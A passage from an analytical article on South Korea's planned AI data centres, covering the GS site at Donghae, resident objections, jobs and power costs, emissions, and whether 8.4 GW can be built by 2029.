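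Naver's project is the smallest, but its timetable is among the more believable because the company is expanding a data centre that already operates. The next 145 MW, due by 2028, depends more on the conditional financing agreed in July.

### Objections from residents and environmental groups

GS held a public meeting in Donghae on 20 November, eight days before the groundbreaking and after the city had issued the building permit. Residents asked for environmental checks and specific commitments on local jobs, according to 이's *동해 GS AI데이터센터 설명회…주민들 "환경 검증·지역 고용 구체화해야* (2026). They have reason to want firm promises. Global Energy Monitor's *Bukpyung power station* reports that in 2021 local critics accused GS's power company of failing to finish the same industrial complex, which it had promised to build along with the coal plant.

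GS has since set up a joint council with the city, presented measures against noise and electromagnetic fields, and rerouted an underground power line away from a traditional market. These concessions are useful, but the noise and heat from the first 100 MW will be a poor guide to what residents would experience living beside 2.4 GW.

GS estimates that the first phase will need a cumulative 70,000 workers during construction and about 1,000 once it is running, including indirect jobs. At 15 trillion won, excluding GPUs, the first phase would cost 15 billion won (about $11 million) per long-term job. *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?* (손, 2026) reports that the American campaign group Food & Water Watch found a similar figure of $13 million per permanent job in Virginia. GS also expects the site to attract suppliers and IT companies, but these have less reason to be near a data centre than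 parts makers have to be near a car factory.

Kim Byung-kwon, who heads the Green Transition Institute, a Korean environmental think tank, doubts that Korean demand can grow fast enough to fill the sites. He said SK and GS probably intend to lease them to foreign technology companies. He is probably right about the tenants, since the government has said it wants to export computing power.

Korean electricity users could pay part of the cost of supplying the data centres, even if the tenants are foreign. If the special rate is lower than that cost, KEPCO will have to recover the difference from its other customers or the state. The 2027 budget already includes new capital for KEPCO. A data centre that uses power from an idle plant nearby could lower costs for everyone, because it would help pay for existing equipment. A site that needs new power stations and long transmission lines is much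 less likely to lower costs.

Emissions depend on the same choice. Coal plants emit roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so running 1.2 GW on coal all year would produce about 9.5 million tonnes. Gas would emit less than half as much carbon dioxide, but it also pollutes the air. Michael Cork, a researcher at Harvard, estimated that fine particles from one Virginia data centre could cause health damage worth $53 million to $99 million a year, according to 손. The government is expanding renewable and nuclear power, but most of the new capacity will arrive after the first data centres open.

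Opposition extends beyond the megaproject sites. In Incheon, west of Seoul, residents objected to 4.7 km of buried high-voltage cable passing near schools and complained that they had no voice on the committee discussing a data centre, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Surging Demand for AIDC*. Moving data centres away from Seoul puts them near fewer people and reduces the need for long transmission lines, but they still need substations and local cables, which residents can delay.

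### Whether 8.4 GW by 2029 is possible

Under GS's new timetable, 1.2 GW at Donghae is due in 2030, so the full 8.4 GW cannot be completed by 2029. The other 7.2 GW is also very unlikely to be ready by then. Only about 200 MW of the programme, less than 3%, is known to be under construction, at Donghae and Ulsan.

Recent building times are not encouraging. SK and AWS allowed three and a half years for 103 MW at Ulsan. GS expects to finish its first 100 MW in about a year and a half, but it would then have to complete another 1.1 GW by the end of 2029. Developers can put up several buildings at once, so the later stages need not take ten times as long. It is harder to secure a gigawatt of electricity and enough transformers and cables for all those buildings at the same time, particularly when several sites and the chip plants need them too.

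The projects with both a size and a completion date total about 1.5 GW by the end of 2029: 1.2 GW at Donghae, 200 MW at Sejong and about 100 MW at Ulsan. SK Telecom's project with Nvidia could add several hundred megawatts or more. If some projects run late, as Donghae already has, 1 GW to 2.5 GW of new capacity looks realistic. That would still be a large increase on Korea's current 2.57 GW.

Developers could go faster by building their own power plants. Elon Musk's company xAI installed 27 gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis and applied to build a plant with 41 more, 손 reports. Korean developers would find this harder because parliament removed the clause on direct purchases from gas plants, and turbines would add to the pollution that residents fear. Unless that changes, the pace of the programme depends mainly on how soon KEPCO can connect the sites.
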